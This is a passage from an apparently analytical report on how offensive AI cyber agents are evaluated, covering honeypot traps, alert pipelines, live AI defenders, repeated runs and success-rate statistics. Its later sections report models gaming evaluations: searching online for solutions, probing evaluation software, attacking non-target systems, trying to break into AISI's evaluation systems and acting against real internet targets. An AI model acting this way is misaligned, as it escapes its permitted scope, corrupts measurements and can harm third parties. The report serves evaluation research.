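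Ghifiardi ran the 60 sessions on his own computer, using a small model with 4 billion parameters and allowing only eight requests per session. A larger model with more time might have found another way in or suspected the canary. He also tested only one target. Even for this model and target, zero thefts in 20 sessions are compatible with a true theft rate of up to 16%.

Ghifiardi's first experiment shows how misleading a few runs can be. The agent, a model with 9.7 billion parameters, ignored the traps beside the real leak and stole the records in both sessions with traps. In the only session without traps, it also found the key but kept trying the wrong address until time ran out. Ghifiardi treats this failure as a mistake by the agent and draws no comparison from it, although the raw results would suggest that traps help attackers.

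The same problem affected one of his tests with several agents. Nobody stole any records, but all 90 attempts to export them went to an address that didn't exist. The traps identified three attackers in that test, but the lack of theft is little evidence of how well they protect records.

The AgentTrap study also has a control without traps, but no version with the flaw fixed. Agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 of 48 with AgentTrap, a fall from 95.8% to 79.2%. CAI and PentestAgent, each running the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accounted for five of the eight lost successes. Most other agents were almost unaffected.

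Each combination of agent and model had only three runs, so small changes are hard to interpret. For example, PentestGPT with Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded twice without a defence, never against a simple fixed trap, and three times against a more elaborate one. Agents are also hard to compare because three ran only Claude models and the other five ran only DeepSeek models, so an agent's resistance may come mostly from its model. Wang, Yu and Sun plan to run many more repetitions.

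Roh and colleagues used traps to decide when to move an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Once their system confirms an attack, it sends all later requests from that visitor to the copy. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in 5 with it. ARTEX compromised it in 20 of 40 tasks without the defence and in none with it, although only 31 of its defended runs were valid.

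Checking the copy as well as the original showed that ARTEX's attacks still worked. In about half of its defended runs, ARTEX exploited the copy while the real application remained intact. An evaluator who looked only at the original might have concluded that the traps had confused the agent or made its attacks fail.

The experiment doesn't show how much the traps contributed, because the defended runs always combined them with the redirection. A further condition could redirect visitors based only on suspicious requests, with no planted bait. If that protected the application equally well, the traps would mainly be useful for feeding the attacker false information.

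### Harmless agents that take the bait

The assumption that only intruders touch a honeypot is less reliable when some legitimate users are AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent with an ordinary task had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the bait page, used the apparently leaked credential instead, and lost its access. In another test with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone.

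Two tests aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, but even a low rate could cause trouble. If a company's own agents did 1,000 tasks a day and triggered a decoy in 1% of them, they would set off ten false alarms a day, while a real intruder might set off only one alarm.

Roh and colleagues check for false alarms by sending an automated visitor through the application after every run with traps and recording whether the system treats it as an attacker. This is a sensible test of ordinary browsing, but a visitor that only follows links wouldn't make the mistake that Ghifiardi observed. The wholesale company would also need to give agents real office tasks, such as finding an invoice on the file server, and count how many try the "backup passwords".

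Ghifiardi recommends that companies treat use of the bait as strong but not conclusive evidence and make their first response easy to reverse. His system blocks the visitor for 15 minutes and leaves everyone else's access unchanged.

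## Measuring warning logs and the effect of a live defender

Agent B left 60 warning logs at the wholesale company, but the company would have sent a defender only two alerts, one for the fake payroll server and one for the canary credential. It would have stored the other 58, and perhaps nobody would ever have read them. Liu and colleagues write that the agents in AgentCyberRange "leave warning logs", but they don't give a number. Readers would need to know both how many warnings there were and what happened to them afterwards.

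### From an action to a response

An attacker's action has to pass through five stages before it leads to a response. The last column shows how each stage could keep Agent B's attempt to guess twenty passwords on the file server from leading to one.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the action could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Event recorded | A sensor records the action | The file server doesn't record failed logins |
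| Warning logged | A rule marks the record as suspicious | The rule needs thirty failures in a minute |
| Alert raised | The software sends the warning to a defender | The company only stores this kind of warning |
| Alert read | A person or AI agent looks at it | It arrives at night among hundreds of others |
| Response made | The defender stops the attacker | The defender blocks one account, but the attacker already has another |

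An evaluator can count how many actions remain at each stage. Suppose Agent B took 400 actions and the sensors recorded 250 of them. The rules marked 60 as suspicious, and two led to alerts. A defender read one of the alerts the next morning, so nobody had a chance to stop the attack despite the 60 warnings. More sensors would help this company little compared with having someone read alerts at night.

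Finding an attack and responding to it also take different skills. *SecRespond* (2026) tested AI agents on investigating break-ins and planning the repairs. Every model scored higher on detection than on planning, and none achieved complete detection and repair in any scenario. A response can fail even when carried out correctly. In AgentCyberRange, antivirus software removed malicious files, but some agents altered the files and quickly regained access.

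### Why the count depends on the sensors

Suppose one agent guesses 200 passwords, while another guesses none but runs 40 unusual programs on the hosts it controls. A range that monitors only logins might log 200 warnings for the first agent and none for the second, while a range that monitors only programs would log none for the first and 40 for the second. The agents' ranking by number of warnings reverses, although neither agent changed its behavior between ranges.

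Commercial products make the problem worse by changing over time. Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers for signs of an attack. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) presents a framework for testing such products in a range. Prinos and Brush ran NodeZero, an automated attacker, against an eight-host lab with Microsoft Defender XDR. On 18 May, Defender recorded 111 blocks against user accounts that it had restricted. On 20 May, in the same lab with the same settings, it recorded 991.

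An evaluator who had tested a different agent on each day might have called the second one nine times noisier. Some of the increase may come from the attacker, because NodeZero doesn't follow exactly the same path every time. But new types of blocking also appeared in the records during the nine-day study, even though nobody had changed the settings.

Old alerts also affected later runs by raising the hosts' risk scores. In some early trials, the product then stopped the attacker so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush eventually cleared all old alerts between runs. Even then, of the accounts NodeZero used, the product restricted essentially only the one that got it in. A different starting account might have produced a very different count.

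Sensors also miss many kinds of attack. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study in which the detection rules of three products covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. A rule that covers a technique may still miss some attacks that use it. An agent that happens to use mostly uncovered techniques will therefore trigger few warnings, even if it isn't trying to avoid detection.

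EDR products also tend to split an attack into separate alerts for each step. At the wholesale company, a defender might see an odd web request, an unusual login on the file server and a large database query, with nothing to connect them. A product that combined all three into one alert would produce a lower alert count but probably give the defender a better chance of stopping the attack.

Some of the product's rules also report each process (running program) at most once an hour, with the time of its first action, so ten attempts within that hour can look like one. This spares analysts duplicate messages, but it makes the records poorly suited to measuring an agent's noise.

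One of these rules is meant to stop password theft. It fired 55 times during tests in which NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal passwords. Most of the 55 events came from ordinary Windows processes, and none fell within a minute of a matching attack. The true detection rate may therefore be far lower than the 15% you get by dividing 55 by 370, though the hourly limit makes it hard to be sure.

Some interventions never appeared in the defender's records. NodeZero detected 15 cases in which something had stopped its code from running, and Prinos and Brush found a matching block for only 13. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate reliably how much the records omit, but they show why an evaluator should compare the defender's records with the attacker's.

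A short scripted attack before each run would help evaluators notice changes in the sensors. If the same script produces 10 warnings before one agent's run and 90 before another's, the two agents' counts aren't comparable. The evaluator should clear the script's alerts before the agent's run starts, and publish the product's version and settings with the results.

Dawson and Wood avoided this problem in StealthBench by having AI judges read transcripts, so gaps in a product's rules couldn't hide a noisy scan. Their main measure is the safe success rate, the share of all runs in which the agent solved the task and a majority of the judges found no stealth failure. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, 53.8%. GLM 5.2 solved a larger share of its tasks (87% against 81%, calculation) but had a safe success rate of 50.4%.

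Each pair of judges agreed on about 90% to 94% of the runs. But agreement doesn't prove they were right, and no human experts checked the verdicts. All three judges were also among the eight models tested, so each helped grade its own runs.

The two methods can give opposite results. Balassone and colleagues report that in eight of the ten attacks on the company network in the 20-experiment study, the attacker took over the defenders' own management software. The attacker's commands then looked like ordinary administration to the network sensors. A judge reading the transcript would see a serious intrusion that a defender might miss. An evaluator needs the transcript to judge the agent's behaviour and the sensor records to estimate what a particular company would notice.

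Liu and colleagues could apply the transcript method to their stored runs, but they would need records from the defensive software to count the warnings the agents triggered.

### Alerts, time and progress

Four measures show more clearly whether a defender could have stopped an attack.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per compromised host | Alerts the agent caused ÷ hosts it took over | Undefined if it took over no hosts |
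| Time to first alert | Time from the agent's first action to the first alert it caused | Has no value for a run without alerts |
| Progress before first alert | Share of the attack chain completed by then | Depends on how the builder divides the chain |
| Success before response | Share of runs in which the agent reaches the objective before a defender with a stated response time would act | Assumes that the response works |

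If Agent B took over three hosts and caused two alerts, it caused 0.67 alerts per compromised host. If it caused the first alert by attacking the payroll server when it controlled only the web server, it had completed a third of the attack chain before that alert.

Alerts per compromised host can be misleading on its own. In the military range where Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded 4,157 alerts, the attacker took over no hosts, so the ratio is undefined. An agent that causes 10 alerts while taking over 10 hosts also has a better ratio than one that causes two alerts while taking over one host, but the first agent gives the defender five times as many chances to notice it. The evaluator should publish both counts along with the ratio.

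Timing shows more directly whether those chances were useful. Suppose an agent triggers its first alert at minute 12 and reaches the customer database at minute 85, leaving the defender 73 minutes to respond. A defender who responds in 60 minutes stops the attack, but one who needs 90 minutes acts after the agent has already had access to the database for 17 minutes.

The same calculation works for a set of runs. The five below are invented, and all times are in minutes.

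| Run | First alert | Objective reached | Time available to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 85 | 73 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | Never | 95 | None |
| 4 | 5 | 150 | 145 |
| 5 | 20 | Never | Not applicable |

Without a defender, the agent succeeds in four of the five runs. If the defender responds in 15 minutes, the agent succeeds only in run 3, which caused no alert. It succeeds in two runs if the response takes 60 minutes and in three if it takes 90. An evaluator can publish the success rate for many response times, so that a company can look up the rate for the time closest to its own.

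Leaving out runs without an alert makes detection look faster. Balassone and colleagues recorded detection times for seven of the ten attacks on the company network, with a median of 35 minutes (calculation). The defenders never detected the other three. Counting those three as slower than the rest raises the median to about 85 minutes (calculation: midpoint of 49 and 120).

The paper's text mentions three undetected attacks across the 20 experiments, but its table lists four. Three more have no detection time for other reasons, such as a crash. An evaluator should report these groups separately.

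### Why a range needs ordinary traffic

The response times above apply only if the defender recognises the first alert as a real attack. This is easy in a range without users. It is harder in a working company, where alerts can also be triggered when employees forget passwords, administrators run unusual programs or backup software copies thousands of files.

Suppose the wholesale company has 50,000 ordinary sessions a day and a detection rule fires on 0.1% of them, producing 50 false alerts. If the rule also catches one real intrusion that day, only one of its 51 alerts, or about 2%, is real. In a range with no ordinary sessions, the same rule would produce only the real alert.

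If a company has 50,000 ordinary sessions and one intrusion a day, a detection rule with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 50 false alerts a day. If the rule caught only half of the intrusions, the company would get about 100 false alerts for each intrusion it caught.

False alerts also slow the response. Suppose all 51 alerts arrive together and a defender needs ten minutes to check each one. If the real alert is in the middle of the queue, the defender spends 250 minutes (25 × 10) on false alerts before reaching it, far longer than the 73 minutes available in the first example.

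Real security teams can face many more alerts. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which analysts received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% were linked to true attacks. That is roughly 2 to 13 attack-related alerts a day (calculation).

Simulated users let an evaluator measure the disruption caused by false alarms. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used them in a network of 37 virtual machines. While the users did office work, an automated attacker tried for two hours to take over hosts. The defender could switch off a host or cut its connection to other parts of the network. Each defender's score combined the damage from the attack with the disruption from its own actions.

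One rule-based defender acted on every alert it saw. It blocked the attacker well but caused so much disruption that its overall score was poor. One of the defenders trained by trial and error consistently did better. Five people experienced in reading logs had the lowest total cost because they handled false alarms better. A test that counted only compromised hosts would have missed this main advantage.

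Defenders built on language models may have a similar weakness. *OpenSec* (2026) warns that a model could classify 94% of alerts correctly and still take action on 97% of them, including the ones it should ignore. The models also differ in how soon they act. GPT-5.2 acted at step 4, before the attacker had moved to another host, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 70% of the exercise investigating first. An early response can protect the network, but it can also shut down an innocent employee's computer, so speed is a useful measure only if the evaluator also counts mistakes.

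A test can measure the effect of ordinary activity in the logs only if other conditions stay the same. *ZERO-APT* (2026) has three defender levels, and the lowest gives an AI model noisy logs and no detection rules. The middle level, which is meant to represent a routine corporate security team, adds four rules but also removes the noise. If the defender does better at this level, the comparison can't show whether the rules or the cleaner logs helped. The clean logs also make this level easier than a routine security team's work, since real office logs are full of ordinary activity.

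### Adding a live defender

A range with a live defender can show whether alerts lead to an effective response. Some AgentCyberRange networks include a simulated defender, but Liu and colleagues don't say which networks, what the defender can do or how often it acted. They also report no runs of the same networks without it, so their results don't show whether it lowered the agents' scores or by how much.

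*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, mainly compares attacks with and without a defender. It reports that attackers achieved 41% to 100% success without a defender and 0% to 55% with one. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended test. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that companies can run on their own computers.

The table below shows the flags captured in two MHBench networks and the hosts taken over in two commercial ranges.

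| Test | No defender | Opus 4.6 as defender | alias2-mini as defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts, defender on one | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 hosts, defender on all | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 hosts, defender on one | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| 30 hosts, defender on all | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 hosts | 6 | 11 |
| Military network | 16 hosts | 0 | 0 |

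The headline range of 0% to 55% excludes the less successful defences. With a defender on only one host, the attacker still captured 67% of the flags in the small network and 60% to 70% in the large one (calculations). When alias2-mini defended the company network, the attacker took over 85% of the hosts (11/13).

The headline figures for the two ranges also seem to use different denominators. The 41% is a share of all available flags (67 of 164). The 55% matches the number of hosts the attacker took over in the company network with a defender (six) divided by the number it took over without one (11). As a share of all 13 hosts, the defended result is 46%.

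The defender had considerable advantages. In the company and military networks, it started 30 minutes before the attacker. It had a full description of the network, administrator passwords for every host and access to the monitoring system, while the attacker had only the addresses of the outer systems. A real company would also know more about its network than an intruder, but it would rarely get half an hour's notice of an attack.

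In the 30-host network, the defenders that covered every host set firewall rules that left all the servers unreachable. The attacker captured no flags, but customers and staff would have been locked out too. Including a penalty for disruption, as Nyberg and colleagues did, would have given these defences much lower scores. A simple check at the wholesale company would be to test whether a customer can still log in and place an order.

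In the company network, the attack took 12 hours and 9 minutes with Opus defending, compared with 4 hours and 11 minutes in the better of two undefended runs. The defended run ended with six compromised hosts and the better undefended run with 11, but the other undefended run also ended with six, partly because some workstations had crashed. That difference could therefore be mostly ordinary variation between runs. The longer time is better evidence that the defender helped, although it comes from a single defended run.

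The attacker still won that run, with help from the defender's own records. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found a new administrator password in the commands the defender had used to change the passwords. More detailed logging would normally help a defender, but only if the logs are secure.

In the military result, comparing zero hosts taken over with a defender to 16 without one exaggerates the defender's effect, because the undefended attack lasted much longer. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the whole network. The researchers stopped the defended runs after less than seven hours because the attacker had made no significant progress for a long time. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker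 took over three hosts, compared with none in the defended runs.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also acknowledge that their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a careful intruder, because their attacker was very noisy.

### The smaller model's mixed results

On MHBench, alias2-mini did about as well as Opus. In the company network, it detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. That makes alias2-mini about six times faster (120/20), although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe it as ten times faster. The smaller model also removed malicious software left over from an earlier break-in, which Opus missed.

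Although alias2-mini detected the attack early, it didn't protect the network. It changed no passwords, and about an hour and 24 minutes after the first detection, the attacker had copied the password data for the whole company (calculated by assuming that both times count from the start of the attack). In the fourth hour, alias2-mini changed the login settings on its own machine and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 hosts, as many as in its better run without a defender.

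In the military network, neither alias2-mini nor Opus lost a host. Both had a final score of zero, and the difference between them is visible only in the records of what each defender did. Opus detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained the attack 16 minutes later. alias2-mini never detected the attacker. It had put its firewall rules on its own machine and was monitoring the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its result mainly to strong passwords and other protections that were already there.

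The researchers had developed the defender's instructions for Opus and gave them to alias2-mini unchanged, so alias2-mini's mistakes may partly reflect unsuitable instructions. That would be worth testing, but a company using this version would still have got the same result.

### One network that always fell and one that never did

Balassone and colleagues ran 20 experiments on the same two networks with the same two defender models, and Opus 4.6 played all five attacker personas. They report that the attacker compromised the company network every time but never the military network.

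The researchers conclude that the design of the network mattered more than the attacker's persona or the defender's model. The military network is divided into well-separated sections, which kept the attacker near its edge. The company network has fewer barriers and several systems with preset passwords.

The split is less clear-cut than it sounds. The paper counts an attack as successful if the attacker gains control of the central login system or takes over at least three hosts by moving through the network. A defence succeeds if the attacker gets no further than one host. An attack that takes over two hosts without gaining control of the login system meets neither definition. One attack on the company network ended with two hosts taken over and was scored as a win for the attacker. An attack on the military network also ended with two, but was scored as a win for the defender because the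 attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended. Another military run was a draw.

The attacker took over an average of 4.6 hosts in the company network when Opus defended it and 9.8 when alias2-mini did. That difference would matter to a company even if both results count as defeats.

Early detection didn't guarantee a better outcome. The fastest detection in the study came after eight minutes, with alias2-mini defending, but the attacker still took over all 12 hosts. In another run, the attacker gained complete control in 84 minutes without Opus detecting the attack. Time to first alert is therefore useful only alongside a record of what the defender did next.

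The networks differ in too many ways for the study to show which feature was decisive. The military network had stronger passwords as well as better separation. Balassone and colleagues also call changing the preset passwords on security tools the single most effective defensive action, which fits poorly with their claim that the network's layout alone decided the outcome. They could test that claim by giving the company network strong passwords without changing its layout, or by removing the military network's barriers but keeping its passwords.

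The time limit is another possible explanation. Each session lasted about six hours, including the defender's 30-minute head start, while the military network had taken about 48 hours to conquer without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the results because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating their scans. That may be true, but the study included no undefended six-hour runs with the same personas for comparison.

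### Commercial ties

Both studies come largely from Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, with co-authors from CYBER RANGES, which sells the military and company ranges. Alias Robotics benefits if its small model looks like a capable defender, and CYBER RANGES benefits if customers want ranges with live opponents. The papers list these affiliations, but Balassone and colleagues declare no competing interests.

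*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports embarrassing failures, including the lockout, so there is little reason to think results were hidden. The paper's emphasis is more of a concern. The abstract says that alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster in a complex company scenario, but only the body of the paper mentions that the model lost 11 of 13 hosts in that scenario.

Prinos and Brush have a similar tie, since they work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the attacker in their tests. Their main findings are about defects in another company's records, and Horizon3.ai could gain if customers trusted attack tests more than their EDR reports. An independent group could check the most important finding fairly easily by running one fixed attack against the same product on several days.

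### Separating preparation from response

A live defender can help by preparing the network before the attack or by responding during it. Both studies always combined the two in the company and military networks, so they can't show how much the response added. An evaluator could separate them with four conditions:

| Condition | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | Nothing | Nothing |
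| Preparation only | Defender has 30 minutes to secure the network | Defender is switched off |
| Response only | Nothing | Defender starts with the attacker |
| Both | Defender has 30 minutes to secure the network | Defender stays active |

If preparation alone stops as many attacks as preparation and live response together, the alerts and the response add little in that network. The response-only condition is closer to a real intrusion, in which the company can learn of the attack only from an alert.

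All four conditions should have the same simulated users, sensors and time limit, and the same regular checks that the company's services still work. The evaluator should also include runs with no attacker, and tell the defender in advance that some runs will have none. A defender that expects an attack every time has no reason to hesitate before shutting down a host. Runs without an attacker also let the evaluator count false alarms directly and measure the harm the defender does by acting on them.

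## Repeating runs and deciding which ones count

An agent can get very different results from two attacks on the same network. In one AgentCyberRange run, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable messaging service with a ready-made tool and failed, but in another it wrote its own attack and took over the host. Liu and colleagues cite this as an example of the agents' unstable performance. An evaluator who had seen only the failed run might have concluded that the model couldn't take over the host.

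### Three ways to score three runs

Liu and colleagues ran each task three times and published three scores. "Pass@1" is the success rate in a single attempt, and "Pass@3 (Avg.)" is the mean of three single attempts. For "Pass@3 (Max)", a flaw or host counts as a success if the agent succeeded on it in any of the three attempts.

The names are confusing because "pass@3" in most AI benchmarks means success in at least one of three attempts. GPT-5.5's comparable figure on the web flaws is 28.2%, and comparing its 16.1% average with another benchmark's pass@3 would underrate the model.

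The choice of score also changes the ranking. These are the results for the company networks at Level 0:

| System | Single attempt | Average of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

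The average is the safest score for comparing agents because a single attempt can give a very different result. Opus comes second on the average but ties for fourth on a single attempt, where Qwen comes second. Kimi's single attempt was more than twice as good as its average. If that attempt was one of the three averaged runs, Kimi compromised five hosts in it and only two in the other two runs combined (calculation).

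The any-of-three score is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. It suits web applications because an attacker can run an agent three times and combine the findings. GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws across three runs, compared with an average of about 18 per run (53 successes ÷ 3).

An any-of-three score is harder to interpret for networks. Each run starts from a fresh copy, so the score may combine a host from the first run with another from the third, although the agent never controlled both at once. A real company's network doesn't reset between attacks, and its defenders keep the alerts from earlier attempts. An evaluator who publishes an any-of-three score should therefore also publish the warnings from all three runs, because an agent that causes two alerts per run gives the company six chances to notice it over three attempts.

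The average alone doesn't determine the any-of-three score. If GPT-5.5 had the same 16.06% chance of exploiting every web flaw, it would exploit about 41% of them (1 − 0.8394³), or 45 flaws, across three runs. It exploited only 31, because it exploited some flaws in several runs and most in none.

### How many flaws more runs might find

The published totals are enough to estimate what further runs would add. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 53 of 330 attempts (calculation: 16.06% of 3 × 110). Liu and colleagues report that it found 17 of its 31 flaws in at least two runs, so it found the other 14 only once. The 17 account for the remaining 39 successes, which is possible only if it found 12 of them twice and five three times (calculation: 12 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 39).

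As with the overlap between two agents' findings, a method for estimating animal populations can help. The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator for repeated surveys, which relies on the animals seen only once or twice. If nearly every animal keeps reappearing, few are probably left to find, but if many appear only once, others have probably escaped notice altogether. Applied to flaws, the formula is:

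estimated total = flaws found + ((runs − 1) ÷ runs) × (found once)² ÷ (2 × found twice)

For GPT-5.5, this gives 31 + (2/3) × 14² ÷ (2 × 12), or about 36 flaws (calculation). More runs would therefore find at least about five flaws that the first three runs missed. The factor of 2/3 corrects for the small number of runs, and without it the estimate would be 39. The approximate 95% interval is wide, from 32 to 51 (calculation).

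An estimate of 36 flaws is 33% of the 110, about the share GPT-5.5 exploited in an average run when it had the addresses of the vulnerable pages. Repeating the attack may partly substitute for hints, though the two methods could expose different flaws.

The estimate assumes that the runs are independent and that each flaw's chance of discovery stays the same from run to run, so the model, prompt and budget must not change. Some flaws can be easier to find than others, but this tends to make the estimate too low, so statisticians treat the estimate as a lower bound. An agent that finds a flaw in 1% of runs would miss it in all three runs 97% of the time (0.99³ ≈ 0.97). The runs therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 is unable to find the remaining 74 flaws.

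A fourth run would be an easy way to check the estimate, which implies that the run would find two or three new flaws (calculation). If it found eight, the estimate would almost certainly be too low.

### What a few runs can't rule out

Small samples are a particular problem when an evaluator wants to report that an agent avoided honeypots. Suppose an agent triggers none in three runs. If its true trigger rate were 63% per run, it would still have about a 5% chance of three clean runs (0.37³). At the usual 95% confidence level, the evaluator can therefore rule out only rates above about 63%.

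The same calculation for other numbers of runs shows how slowly the limit falls:

| Runs without a trigger | Highest trigger rate still compatible (one-sided 95% bound, calculation) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

To get good evidence that the trigger rate is below 5%, a company would need about 59 runs with no triggers. The same calculation applies to any other event that never happened during the runs, such as an alert or an attempt to leave the range.

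Success in every run also leaves the true success rate uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which shows that it is reliable on that range, but the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (calculation). Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, which shows that the attack was possible for it, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% (calculation: two-sided 95% interval).

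Counting hosts can make a sample look larger than it is, because hosts on the same chain aren't independent trials. An agent that fails early can't reach the later ones. GPT-5.5 took over 39 of 123 targets in the company networks, or 31.7% (calculated from three runs at the 41 scored hosts that the published rates imply). The 95% interval around that rate would run from about 24% to 40% only if the 123 targets were independent.

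In the extreme case, an agent would compromise either every host in a network or none. Each run would then provide one result instead of about five, and the interval would widen to between 13% and 50% (calculated from 24 runs). The real uncertainty probably lies between that of the narrower and wider intervals. This dependence between hosts is also a reason not to use Chao's formula on them.

Evaluators can allow for the dependence by resampling whole networks. They would repeatedly draw eight networks at random from the eight tested, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average each time. The spread of those averages shows how much the result depends on which networks the builder included. The spread is likely to be wide, because Liu and colleagues found that the best agents took over nearly everything in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others.

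Extra runs are expensive, so it helps to repeat tasks where another run would be most informative. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps repeating tasks while the results are uncertain and stops once the estimates are precise or stable. The stopping rule must not depend on whether the evaluator likes the result, because an evaluator who repeats a test until an agent triggers a honeypot will nearly always have a trigger to report.

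### Refusals and broken runs

Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of its network runs, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its success rates. They don't say how many runs the model started. They mention the refusals beside the Level 0 results, which would normally come from 24 runs (8 × 3), but the 12 refusals may be spread over the 72 runs (8 × 3 × 3) at all three hint levels.

Whether refusals count as zero makes a considerable difference to Opus's ranking. If all 12 refusals were among the 24 Level 0 runs, counting them as zero would lower its average from 15.0% to about 7.5% and move it from second place to fifth. If they were spread evenly over 72 runs, its average would be about 12.5% and it would come third. Both calculations assume that Opus refused equally often in easy and difficult networks.

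Opus's published average suggests that at least one refused or broken run was not replaced. The other five averages each match a whole number of successes out of 123, within rounding. Opus's equals about 18.5 successes, which would make sense if one network had only two completed runs.

Whether to count refusals depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A score from completed runs is more useful for judging what an attacker could do after getting around the refusals. For a similar reason, AISI switches off developers' misuse filters in its cyber tests. A score that includes every run is closer to what an ordinary customer could get the released model to do. The evaluator can easily publish both scores.

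Leaving out refusals may also bias the first score. If a model tends to refuse only after it has broken into several hosts, excluding those runs removes some of its most successful ones. The evaluator should therefore record when each refusal happened and how many hosts the agent controlled by then.

Evaluators need a rule for technical faults too. Liu and colleagues also excluded runs with an unstable connection to the model, but they warn that this instability may have lowered the measured performance. Presumably some affected runs stayed in the results.

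Evaluators should set the rule for repeating runs before looking at any scores, and apply it to successful runs as well as failures. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a fifth of its runs have a brief connection fault that doesn't affect the result. Repeating only the failed runs with a fault would raise the measured success rate from 50% to 55% (50% + 50% × 20% × 50%).

For the wholesale company, the rules could look like this:

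| What happened | Effect on the success rate | What to publish as well |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran out of time or steps | The run counts | Share of runs that reached the limit |
| The agent refused to continue | Calculate the rate with and without the run | When it refused, and its progress by then |
| The connection to the model failed | Repeat the run, whatever the result | Number of repeated runs |
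| The agent's attack crashed a service it needed | The run counts | The crash and its effect on staff |
| The builder's mistake made the task impossible | Leave out the run | Anything the agent did outside the task |

### Successes that break the rules

A run that reaches its goal by cheating shouldn't count as a success. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. Calling a run cheating doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

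Every model in the study attempted to cheat in some cyber runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The rates appear in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

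AISI used an AI model to search the records and treats these rates as lower bounds, because the search may have missed some attempts to cheat. The rates also include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing any capability result, and as far as the institute knows, no successful cheating remains in its published figures.

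One common method was to search the internet for a solution. CAISI calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from training on the answers, because it can affect even a task newer than the model. It can also happen without the internet. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it.

Online searches would be especially likely to distort results on AgentCyberRange, because about half its web flaws are publicly known. Liu and colleagues restricted the agents to the benchmark's own targets, which should have prevented such searches.

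Models also probed the evaluation software for answers and attacked systems that weren't targets, including the machine they were running on. In a range that counts marker files, an agent that gained control of the computer running the whole range might be able to place a file on every host without attacking any of them. The evaluator should compare surprising successes with the network records and keep those records where the agent can't change them.

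Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't enough. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

An evaluator can score a run in several ways after confirming that the agent cheated. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and uses a published solution in ten of them.

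| Treatment of the ten runs | Success rate (calculation) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 50% | The agent would have succeeded anyway |
| Leave out | 44% (40 of 90) | The agent would have done as well as in its other runs |
| Count as failures | 40% | The agent would have failed without the solution |

If the evaluator can't repeat the runs with the shortcut closed, they should report the result as a range from 40% to 50%. If an agent tried to cheat, failed, and then solved the task properly, the run should still count as a success, but the evaluator should report the attempted cheating.

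### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI described an early warning in the same study. A setup error had made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

The incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest tests came days after it published that study. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet.

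| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (calculation) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 (calculation) | 0 | 0 |

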